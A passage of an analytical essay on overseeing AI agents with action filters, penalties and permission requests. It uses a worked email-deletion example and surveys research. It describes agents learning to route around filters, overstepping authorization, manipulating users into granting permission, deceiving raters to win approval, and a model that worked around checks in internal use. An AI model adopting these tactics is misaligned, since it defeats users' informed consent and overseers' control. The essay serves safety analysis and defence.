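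The resemblance isn't exact. Langlois and Everitt ran one extra test with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The agent had three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the more it favoured an action, the less often that action ran. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly below Q-learning at −0.46. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other methods, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

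A filter that reacts only to the current call is a simpler case, and I expect a model trained with policy gradients to learn from its blocks if the filter is on during training. A supervisor who reacts to the model's general tendencies is closer to the REINFORCE test.

There is more direct evidence that models trained this way pursue the reward and neglect rules outside it. Li and Shi trained language models on simulated administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. Models rewarded only for the outcome broke the rules in nearly every run. Training that penalized each violation and rewarded compliant steps brought violations close to zero without hurting success. On a benchmark of real shell commands, a penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run.

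### Taking the filter away after training

There is little reason to expect that an agent trained with an action mask will stop needing it. Huang and Ontañón point out that the mask makes the training signal for a forbidden action's score exactly zero, so the agent never learns that the action is bad.

Other filters can also leave the agent dependent on them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. The filter corrected unsafe commands, and the drone lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. These are the average scores out of 250, not counting penalties:

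| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone relied on the filter and could barely follow the path without it. With larger penalties, it flew equally well with or without the filter. But all of the drones broke the limits once the filter was gone, so the good scores in the last two rows don't mean they had become safe.

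Training with the filter on has clear benefits if the filter stays on after training. The filter reduced violations during training from 82.8% of steps to about 0.2%. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots that play against each other, also calls keeping the same filter critical, because the robots learn tactics that avoid needless corrections from it.

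A language-model agent can learn more from a filter if its designer trains it on the filter's decisions. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt AgentDojo tasks and checked each run against a fixed set of rules. Yu then trained the model to prefer successful runs without violations over runs cut off right after a forbidden call.

On new tasks with the filter off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the runs to avoid were failures without violations, the share was still 31.9%, so most of the improvement came from the filter's decisions. With the filter on, the filter intervened in 8.8% of runs instead of 39.2%.

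Unpermitted deletions in a tenth of runs are still far too many, so Yu keeps the filter as a backstop. Yu also measured violations with the same rules used in training, so any kind of breach those rules miss would go undetected in both training and testing.

### Should a blocked attempt reduce the reward?

With a perfect filter and no penalty, the email agent gets zero reward whether it tries to delete the messages after a refusal or leaves them alone, so it may keep trying. Any penalty for the attempt, even 0.1, makes leaving them alone the higher-scoring choice.

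Now suppose the filter catches only a share $f$ of attempts, and each blocked attempt subtracts $L$. After a refusal, an attempt is worth $(1-f)b - fL$, so the agent obeys if

$$L > \frac{b(1-f)}{f} = \frac{b}{f} - b.$$

Blocking therefore lowers the required penalty by $b$, the value of the deletion. For a batch worth 10:

| Share of attempts detected | Penalty needed without blocking | Penalty needed with blocking |
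|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 |

Combining a filter and a penalty works very well when detection is good but hardly helps in a blind spot, because both rely on the same detector. A separate check is more useful there. Suppose an audit of the mailbox catches half of the deletions that slip past the filter, and the agent loses 30 points for each one caught. The script from the start of this section is then worth $0.95 \times (10 - 0.5 \times 30) = -4.75$, and the agent does better by asking for permission.

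Microsoft combines penalties with enforcement in a system for training agents with Agent Lightning. *ADR-0024*, its record of the design decision, warns that training could otherwise reward violations that help complete a task, or produce agents that learn to get around controls. Violations of low, medium and high severity therefore subtract increasing amounts from the reward, and a critical violation ends the run. The system logs every violation and whether it was blocked. The penalties are meant to supplement runtime enforcement so that safety doesn't depend on it alone. The record gives no test results.

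Ending the run deters the agent less when fewer batches remain. If the email agent has nine more batches to handle, each worth 5 on average, it loses 45. On the last batch it loses nothing, so the design also needs a separate penalty if the deletion has already gone through.

Penalties for blocked attempts can also make the agent fail to act when it should. When Li and Shi trained a model with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, its success rate fell to zero every time, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violations. They recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and adding a small reward for the compliant step, which for the email agent would be asking for permission. The agent must not be able to gain reward by asking needless questions. Yu's model completed slightly more tasks overall after training, but its success rate on travel tasks that required it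 to change something fell from 64.3% to zero.

The penalty can also hide the problem. Suppose the filter catches the ordinary delete command every time but the script only 5% of the time. A penalty of 20 lowers the ordinary command's value from 0 to −20 but the script's only from 9.5 to 8.5. The agent stops making the attempts that the designer would have noticed, but the script remains its best option.

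A filter that explains why it blocked a call can provide some of the benefit without a penalty. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a filter on five language models and found that agents often repeat a blocked call if the filter gives no reason. When the filter explained what was missing, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly, for example after getting confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

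### Do more capable models overstep more?

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 language models on 648 tasks that offer both a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the user asks the agent to set up a poll for a meeting time and close it once four people have voted. Some agents also looked up the voters' profiles or sent calendar invitations, though nobody was attacking them or telling them to do so. Across the study's 25,207 runs, which include tests of different agent frameworks, agents most often overstepped by accessing more data than the task allowed.

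With ordinary tool calling, the models that completed more tasks also overstepped more:

| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models | 27–63% | 3–17% |
| Three Mistral models and MiniMax-M2.7 | 71–83% | 24–39% |
| Five Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90–93% | 43–61% |

The tasks rarely required the models to take unauthorized actions. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run across eight models succeeded without one. Every successful run included an unauthorized action in only 5% of the tasks.

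This looks like an effect of optimization pressure, but the benchmark can't isolate it. Nobody varied how hard the same model was trained while keeping everything else fixed, and the 13 models differ in architecture, data and training. There are also several signs that something else is involved:

- A model that does little has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but completed only 27% of its tasks.
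- Within a family, larger models didn't always overstep more. The rate rose from 45% to 61% across four Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, but it was 43% for the one with 397 billion.
- After adjustment for model family and type of task, runs that completed the task were hardly more likely to include an unauthorized action. The odds ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no relationship.
- The benchmark's automatic screening passed a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped. One of the two models used for those trials later had the highest rate of all 13.

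The screening also means the rates describe behaviour under temptation and are probably higher than in ordinary use. The trend isn't inevitable either, since GPT-6 Astra overstepped less than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. The Road Runner experiment is better evidence about optimization pressure because it kept the same agent and blocker as training continued.

Checks that consider one action at a time may be especially weak against persistent agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long-running tasks had sometimes worked around such checks during internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained it further, partly to help it remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole trajectory so far and can pause the session and alert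 the user.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and then restored limited access. Unlike a shield, such a monitor can respond to sequences of actions that nobody modelled, though it can make mistakes. If a developer also used its alerts as a penalty in training, the agent could learn what the monitor misses, too.

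## What if the agent can influence whether permission is given?

A perfect action filter stops the email agent from deleting anything without the user's permission, but it also makes that permission valuable to the agent. Suppose the agent can add a line to its request that pressures the user, such as a false warning that the mailbox is about to stop receiving mail. Adding the line subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward and raises the chance that the user agrees from 0.6 to 0.9. Asking neutrally and obeying the answer still has an expected reward of 5. With the added line, the expected reward is $-1.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7.5$, so training favours adding it.

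In 30% of runs, the agent deletes messages that the user would have kept if the agent had asked neutrally. The log still records no breaches, and the agent has not tampered with the filter. Permission is valid only if it is informed, but the permission automaton moves to Granted whenever the user says yes, even if the user was not informed.

### Stricter rules make a yes worth more

As before, the deletion is worth $b$, asking subtracts $k$, the user agrees with probability $q$, and each breach brings a penalty $L$. After a refusal, the agent gets the larger of 0 and $b - L$, so asking is worth

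$$V(q) = -k + qb + (1-q)\max(0,\ b-L),$$

and each unit of $q$ adds

$$b - \max(0,\ b-L) = \min(b, L).$$

An agent that obeys refusals can delete only if it gets a yes, so raising the probability of a yes adds 10 times the increase to its expected reward. An agent that asks and then overrides refusals deletes either way, so a yes only spares it the penalty, and raising the probability adds $L$ times the increase.

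| Design | Value of neutral request | Value of pressing request | Gain from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Penalty of 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Budget of 0.1 breaches per run | 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Penalty above 10, or a perfect filter | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Below a penalty of about 1.67, the agent deletes without asking and has no reason to influence anyone. Above that, the gain from pressing grows with the penalty until the penalty reaches 10. A budget of 0.1 breaches per run doesn't protect against this either. Users refuse only 10% of the time after the pressing line, so the agent can override every refusal and stay within the budget.

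Weak enforcement still leads to more unwanted deletions than the filter. With a penalty of 5, the agent deletes every batch, including the 40% that users would have kept after a neutral request, whereas with the filter it deletes 30% against their wishes.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result about an agent with a shutdown button, where pressing the button plays the same role as the user's refusal. If the agent expects too little utility after a shutdown, it will give up some utility elsewhere to make people less likely to press the button. If it expects too much, it will do the same to get the button pressed.

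The email agent learns to press users to agree only if its training includes people, real or simulated, whose answers depend on the wording. If the simulated user agrees 60% of the time whatever the message says, adding a line that presses them to agree only lowers the agent's reward by 0.5.

### What happens when models train on approval

Training on human approval produced deceptive behaviour well before language-model agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people repeatedly compared two video clips of a robot and picked the one where it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

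In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

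In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. It treated everyone else properly, so it did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) adds evidence from human evaluators. Ordinary training taught a model to persuade them even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it did after ordinary training. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused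 most of the problem.

Newer studies have found the same pattern in other tasks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences:

| Task | Gain in approval | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
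| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful, so telling the email agent in its prompt not to mislead the user may not be enough.

Whether a model deceives also depends on what it stands to gain. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared Llama models before and after the usual training to follow instructions. In cooperative tasks, the training reduced deception by up to 70%. In a housing task where deception helped the model succeed, deception rose by 32% in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 235% in the 70-billion-parameter model. An agent that is rewarded only after it gets permission is in a situation closer to the housing task.

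A small group of users can change a model's behaviour. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a model's deception rate rose from 26.94 to 30.51 when 10% of the users it learned from were biased. Skill at persuasion also carries over to new targets. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade one other model and found that it also became more persuasive to two others. An email agent trained on simulated users could learn techniques that work on real people.

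*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem can reinforce itself. Tired users approve quickly, so training on approvals rewards whatever the agent did when users were tired. The agent may then learn to choose plans and explanations that users are unlikely to examine closely, or to ask at times when they are unlikely to check. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the studies above rewarded sales, votes, ratings or persuasion, not permission. But in each case, the agent is rewarded when a person responds favourably.

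### Fixed wording for requests

The simplest remedy is to have the system write the request. The agent picks an action and a batch of messages, and a template turns these into "May I delete these 40 newsletters?" with a list of the messages. The agent can no longer include the pressing line, so asking is worth 5 again.

This assumes that the agent can influence the answer only through wording, but it may also choose when to ask. If users agree 80% of the time late at night, waiting until then to ask gives an expected reward of $-1 + 0.8 \times 10 = 7$. The agent can also bury thirty receipts in a list of two hundred messages, or mention storage problems in an unrelated message an hour before asking. The designer can fix the timing and batch size too, but every fixed choice makes the agent less useful. A template also prevents the agent from giving a helpful explanation that nobody anticipated.

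Extra confirmation steps have a similar limit. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes a project. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who is deliberately trying to get the project deleted, because a user who believes the false warning will type the words.

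### Penalties for pressure

A designer could instead let the agent write freely and subtract $P$ from its reward whenever a detector flags pressure. The pressing line gains 2.5, so if the detector catches it half the time, any $P$ above 5 removes the incentive to use it.

The agent then has a reason to look for pressure that the detector misses. Suppose a friendlier message with a subtle omission also subtracts 0.5, raises agreement to 0.8, and never triggers the detector. That message is worth $-1.5 + 8 = 6.5$, more than the 5 for a neutral request, and no value of $P$ changes that. Soares and colleagues argued more generally that a penalty for manipulation leads the agent to search for ways of changing people's beliefs that don't match the definition of manipulation. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search will probably fail.

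Williams and colleagues saw something like this in the booking task. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Filtering still reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. Mixing in standard safety data helped less, even at 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

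### Rewarding what users think later

A false warning works because the user does not yet know what they will lose. *RLHS* (2025) therefore trains models on feedback given after a simulation of the consequences. Users were at first more satisfied with models trained on immediate feedback, but models trained on hindsight feedback got better ratings later and left users better off.

Suppose the email agent earns the 10 only if the user is still content a week later. If everyone swayed by the warning regrets the deletion, pressing is worth $-1.5 + 0.6 \times 10 = 4.5$, and the neutral request is worth more. But if half of them never notice what is missing, pressing is worth $-1.5 + 0.75 \times 10 = 6$. The method assumes that the harm becomes visible in time and that the agent can't also influence the later judgement.

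### Removing the reward that flows through the answer

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive itself. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The user's answer is both. Ordinary training credits the agent for every effect of its request, including the path from the request through the answer to the deletion. A path-specific objective leaves out that path. It scores an action $a$ as

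$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the answer that the user would have given after a default action $\bar a$.

For the email agent, the default can be the neutral request. Both messages are then scored with its agreement probability of 0.6, so the neutral one is worth 5 and the pressing one $-1.5 + 0.6 \times 10 = 4.5$. This gives the agent no reason to press, and the designer doesn't have to define pressure. The agent still waits for the real answer, and the filter still enforces that answer.

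In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The long path is worth 1, and the short path is worth 10 once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person falls in for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, an email agent with this objective would act on permission the user gave freely, but wouldn't try to get the user to give it.

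They also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

The method must therefore also assume what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Suppose the most alarming request is also the shortest, so that sending it saves 0.5. It then scores $-0.5 + 6 = 5.5$, and the agent chooses it because it is short, but the request still misleads the user.

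The designer also has to know how users would have answered the neutral default request. For a single request, the designer can estimate this by sending the default to some users at random. Over many steps, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect, so the designer needs a good simulation or a rougher estimate, such as one that assumes users' views stay as they were at the start.

### Making the agent indifferent to the answer

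Indifference methods change the reward so that the agent gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with the example of an AI that people can destroy with explosives if it misbehaves. Unless the AI is indifferent to the explosion, it has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person holding it.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent is compensated for a shutdown with a reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected to gain. For the email agent, this means a reward of 10 when the user refuses. With the filter in place, a neutral request is then worth $-1 + 10 = 9$ whatever the answer, and a pressing one is worth 8.5.

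The compensation for a refusal has to match the batch's value to the agent. If the compensation is 10 and the batch is worth 50, the agent still gains 0.4 for each percentage point it adds to the probability of agreement. If the compensation is 15 and the batch is worth 10, the agent does better when it is refused, so it might make its requests sound alarming. A small error does no harm here, because the agent gains from using the pressing line only if the compensation is below about 8.3.

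Even exact compensation causes three problems:

- **Pointless requests.** Soares and colleagues prove that before the answer arrives, the agent acts as if a shutdown were impossible. The email agent would act as if every user were going to agree. A request that the user has a 1% chance of granting is still worth 9, so the agent would ask about everything in the mailbox.
- **Arranged refusals.** In one of their examples, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can raise its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, because the compensation is then based only on the cases with heads. An email agent could likewise try to get refusals for batches that turn out to be worthless.
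- **No care for what happens after a refusal.** The agent won't accept even the smallest cost to make sure that its other programs obey a shutdown. If the email agent hands the deletion to a script, it has no reason to make the script stop when the user says no.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that can create its own permission. At the door of a concert, the robot gives out wristbands meant for adults, and it later sells drinks to people who wear them. Half of the guests are adults, the robot guesses who is an adult with two-thirds accuracy, and a person checks 1% of guests. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody.

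One of their solutions bases the reward for a drink on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then serves only people it believes are adults. This is close to the path-specific objective, but when applied to permission, the reward depends on a hypothetical answer, so the real answer no longer controls the agent. A user might refuse today something they would normally agree to, and the filter has to enforce that refusal.

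Another solution is to count the reward for drinks only when a person also checks the guest. Similarly, the email provider could send the user its own neutral question in 1% of cases, before the user reads the agent's request, and count the reward only in those cases, multiplied by 100. The pressing line then can't increase the reward, so a request that includes it is worth 4.5, compared with 5 for a neutral request. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which cases count.

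*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares compensation with a later method called causal indifference. An agent using this method plans for both answers, giving each a fixed weight that its actions can't change. It therefore has no reason to influence the answer, but it has a reason to prepare for a refusal, for instance by making sure its script can be stopped. The remaining weakness is that the agent gains nothing by informing the user, so it leaves out a clear list of the receipts if writing one reduces its reward by 0.5.

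*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a designer can always make an agent completely indifferent by deleting every reward from the model it plans with, but the agent then has no reason to do its task.

### Which influence is legitimate?

Any request influences the answer, even a neutral one. Suppose a complete list of the messages reveals thirty receipts, and the probability that the user agrees falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The user is better off for seeing the list, but including it lowers an obedient agent's expected reward by 1. The incentive to give false warnings is therefore also an incentive to leave out true ones. A rule against all influence would forbid both true and false warnings.

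*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP with a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind. This variable determines how the person evaluates each action, and the agent's actions can change it. The paper defines a policy as influencing the person if $\theta$ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. By this definition, an honest list of receipts counts as influence if it changes how the user values the deletion.

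In the paper's main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now rates this at −100 each time, but once he believes the theories, he rates it at 100. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it has more than two steps. The same numbers could also describe a change in Bob that looks like an improvement, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable.

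They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections that the agent has talked the person out of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
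| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
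| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. It rules out the false warning, because the user who wanted to keep the messages is worse off. But it may also rule out the neutral request, since a user who will refuse loses a little time answering and would rather not be asked.

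Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help either. Suppose one false warning makes a user suspicious, and the probability that they agree to a later neutral request falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Each of those requests is then worth 1 less to the agent, so after three of them it has lost more than the 2.5 it gained from the warning. An agent that takes those requests into account won't send the warning. But if agreeing once makes users more likely to agree again, a longer horizon makes pressing them more attractive.

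Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious agents or decide which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how.

Carey and Everitt offer one possible standard. They call a person "vigilant" if that person stops the agent whenever stopping it has the better expected outcome for them, given what they know. An agent may then influence the user as long as the user still refuses whenever refusing is better. This standard allows the list of receipts but not the false warning. However, checking vigilance requires knowing what is good for the user, and an agent that knew this would have little need to ask permission. The standard also permits some manipulation, for instance of the user's mood, if the agent does enough good to outweigh it.

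For routine permissions, a designer can at least measure the agent's influence by having the provider send its own neutral, complete request in a random sample of cases and comparing the answers with those the agent gets. With 100 cases of each kind, a gap between 60% and 90% agreement is easy to detect. A gap doesn't prove manipulation, because the agent may have explained something useful, but the designer can use it to decide which messages to read. The comparison is much less likely to detect the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If the agent presses only the 2% of users who are easiest to sway, overall agreement rises from 60% to 60.6%, and the provider would need tens of thousands of requests to detect the change.

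## What happens when the permission rule is wrong or unclear?

Every design so far enforces a written rule and relies on a program to interpret what the user said. The rule or the interpretation can differ from what people intended, which is called misspecification.

### Four kinds of error

A designer can leave a harmful action off the list of actions that need permission. Suppose the list covers deletion but not reporting a message as spam. Reporting clears the mailbox just as well, but it also makes the mail provider block the sender permanently. Reporting the newsletters without asking is worth 10 to the email agent, compared with 5 for asking to delete them and obeying the answer, and 6 for the best policy within a budget of 0.1 breaches. So the agent reports them as spam whether the designer enforces the deletion rule with a large penalty, a budget or a shield, and the log records no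 breaches.

An AI reviewer has a better chance here because it can recognize a harmful action that nobody listed. For example, Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, an action few designers would think to write a rule about.

The opposite error is to require permission for a harmless action, such as archiving a newsletter when nobody would object. Archiving earns a reward of only 1, and asking first cancels it, so under a penalty of 20 or a shield the agent may leave the newsletters unarchived. Under a budget, each breach gains 1 if the agent archives without asking and 10 if it deletes after being refused permission, so it uses its budget on deletions and does not archive the newsletters.

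Designers can partly choose between these two errors. The Progent filter blocks every call that no rule allows, so it would have stopped the spam reports, but it also blocks any harmless action that the rules omit.

The third error is misreading what the user permitted, for instance when the user's "sounds fine" was about something else. Every design that relies on the permission automaton then treats the deletion as permitted. An AI reviewer reads the conversation independently, but Claude Code's documentation, quoted by the software developer Willison, warns that its classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

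Finally, a designer can choose the right rule but attach the wrong number to it, such as a penalty that is too low or a budget that is too high.

| Error | Penalty | Budget (CMDP) | Shield | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action left off the list | No effect | No effect | No effect | May block it |
| Harmless action put on the list | Agent avoids it unless the gain exceeds the penalty | Agent does it only if no other breach gains more | Agent has to ask every time | May allow it, if the designer lets it waive the rule |
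| Refusal read as a grant | No penalty | Not counted | Deletion goes ahead | May notice, or make the same mistake |
| Wrong penalty or budget | Small error can reverse the behaviour | Breach rate changes in proportion | No number to get wrong, unless the shield allows some risk | No number, but its instructions can be too strict or too lax |

### When the user says "sounds fine"

Suppose the agent has asked to delete the newsletters, and the user's reply, "sounds fine", might refer to something else. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the reply being permission. It can delete now, or it can ask a plain yes-or-no question and obey the answer. Asking subtracts a further $c = 1$ from its reward. As before, the deletion is worth $b = 10$ and a breach brings a penalty $L$.

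Deleting now is worth $b - (1-p)L$, because the penalty applies only if the user did not mean yes. Asking again is worth $pb - c$, because the agent then deletes only if the user did. Deleting now is better when

$$b - (1-p)L > pb - c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (1-p)(L-b) < c.$$

For any penalty above $b$, the agent therefore stops asking at

$$p = 1 - \frac{c}{L-b}.$$

| Penalty | Deletes without asking again when $p$ exceeds |
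|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 110 | 0.99 |
| 1,010 | 0.999 |
| Infinite | Never: $p$ would have to be exactly 1 |

If $p$ is below 0.1, asking again isn't worthwhile either, and the agent leaves the messages alone.

The value of $p$ depends on more than the user's words. Parac and colleagues describe a detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it reports an event that happened, and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when nothing happened. Suppose both are 95% and 60% of users agree to the request. When the detector reports a grant, the probability that it is right is

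$$p = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 0.966.$$

With a penalty of 20, the agent deletes, and with 110, it asks again. If only 10% of users agree to requests of this kind, the same report gives $p \approx 0.68$, and the agent asks again with either penalty. An unclear yes is weaker evidence when few people would allow what the agent asked to do.

In a constrained MDP, the multiplier replaces $L$. If each reply has a 0.8 probability of being a grant and the agent has a budget of 0.1 breaches, it deletes immediately after half of the replies and asks again after the other half. Training settles on a multiplier of 15, where the formula gives a threshold of exactly 0.8.

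This calculation assumes that the agent judges its own uncertainty correctly. If the penalty is 20, an agent that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will delete without asking again. It will earn 6 on average, whereas asking again would have earned 7. A penalty of 110 would have made it ask again.

The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually finds out what the user meant. If the training program uses the same detector to decide when to apply the penalty, the agent isn't penalized when the detector mistakes a refusal for permission, so training gives it no reason to ask again.

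### Absolute rules under risk

The infinite penalty in the table corresponds to an absolute moral rule, one that holds whatever the consequences. Philosophers disagree about what such a rule requires of somebody who isn't sure whether an act would break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers, using the rule that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person:

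- The rule forbids any risk of breaking it. Courts could then never punish anybody, because no verdict is completely certain.
- The rule applies only when a breach is certain. It would then almost never apply.
- The rule applies when the probability of a breach is above some threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a problem with the threshold, the option that looks most sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells their example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but never one who is unaware of the danger, and you don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

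Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being unaware. Shooting either one alone is permissible. But the chance that at least one is unaware is $1 - 0.92^2 \approx 15\%$, so shooting both is forbidden. If we instead apply the rule to each shot separately, it permits killing both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that hits them both.

One option is to limit the total risk from a series of acts, much as a budget limits breaches. Huemer objects that even a very careful court system would exceed any such limit after enough trials. Jurors who had once convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would also need stronger evidence to convict the next time.

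*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by basing the rule on what each individual is entitled to object to. The risk then has to stay below the threshold for each person separately, so you may shoot both skiers. But the problem returns when several acts put the same person at risk, which is normal for an email agent with one user. Huemer adds that a per-person limit can favour spreading harm at random. With a limit of 1%, a mail provider could wipe the mailboxes of 9,000 users chosen by lot from a million, because each user's risk is only 0.9%.

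In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) argues from stochastic dominance that the threshold isn't arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss, then helping dominates going to the game exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 0.5. Tarsney treats this as a minimum standard and accepts that it seems too lax for serious rules, since a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent.

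Tarsney argues that you make a separate choice about each skier, even if a single bullet carries out both choices. But if you can only shoot both or neither, the view implies that you may not shoot both, even though doing so would have been permissible if you could have shot them separately. Tarsney acknowledges this as a drawback.

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that some such drawback is unavoidable for any theory that judges a risky act only by its own risk. No such theory can meet all four of these conditions: give a verdict on every act, allow some risks, forbid some acts that might be harmless, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Other absolute theories can meet all four, and one candidate compares each act with the alternatives. A comparative rule might forbid an email agent from deleting emails after an unclear reply whenever it can ask again. The designer would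 still have to decide what counts as unclear.

Huemer proposes giving up absolute rules. If a breach that is sure to happen has a finite weight $W$, a probability $p$ of a breach has weight $pW$. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how finite weights can come close to an absolute rule. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, then saving any number of lives can't justify an act that is sure to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one. A penalty larger than the email agent's largest possible gain works the same way. Tarsney replies that such a theory gives up most of what made the rule distinctive.

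### Choosing a filter's threshold

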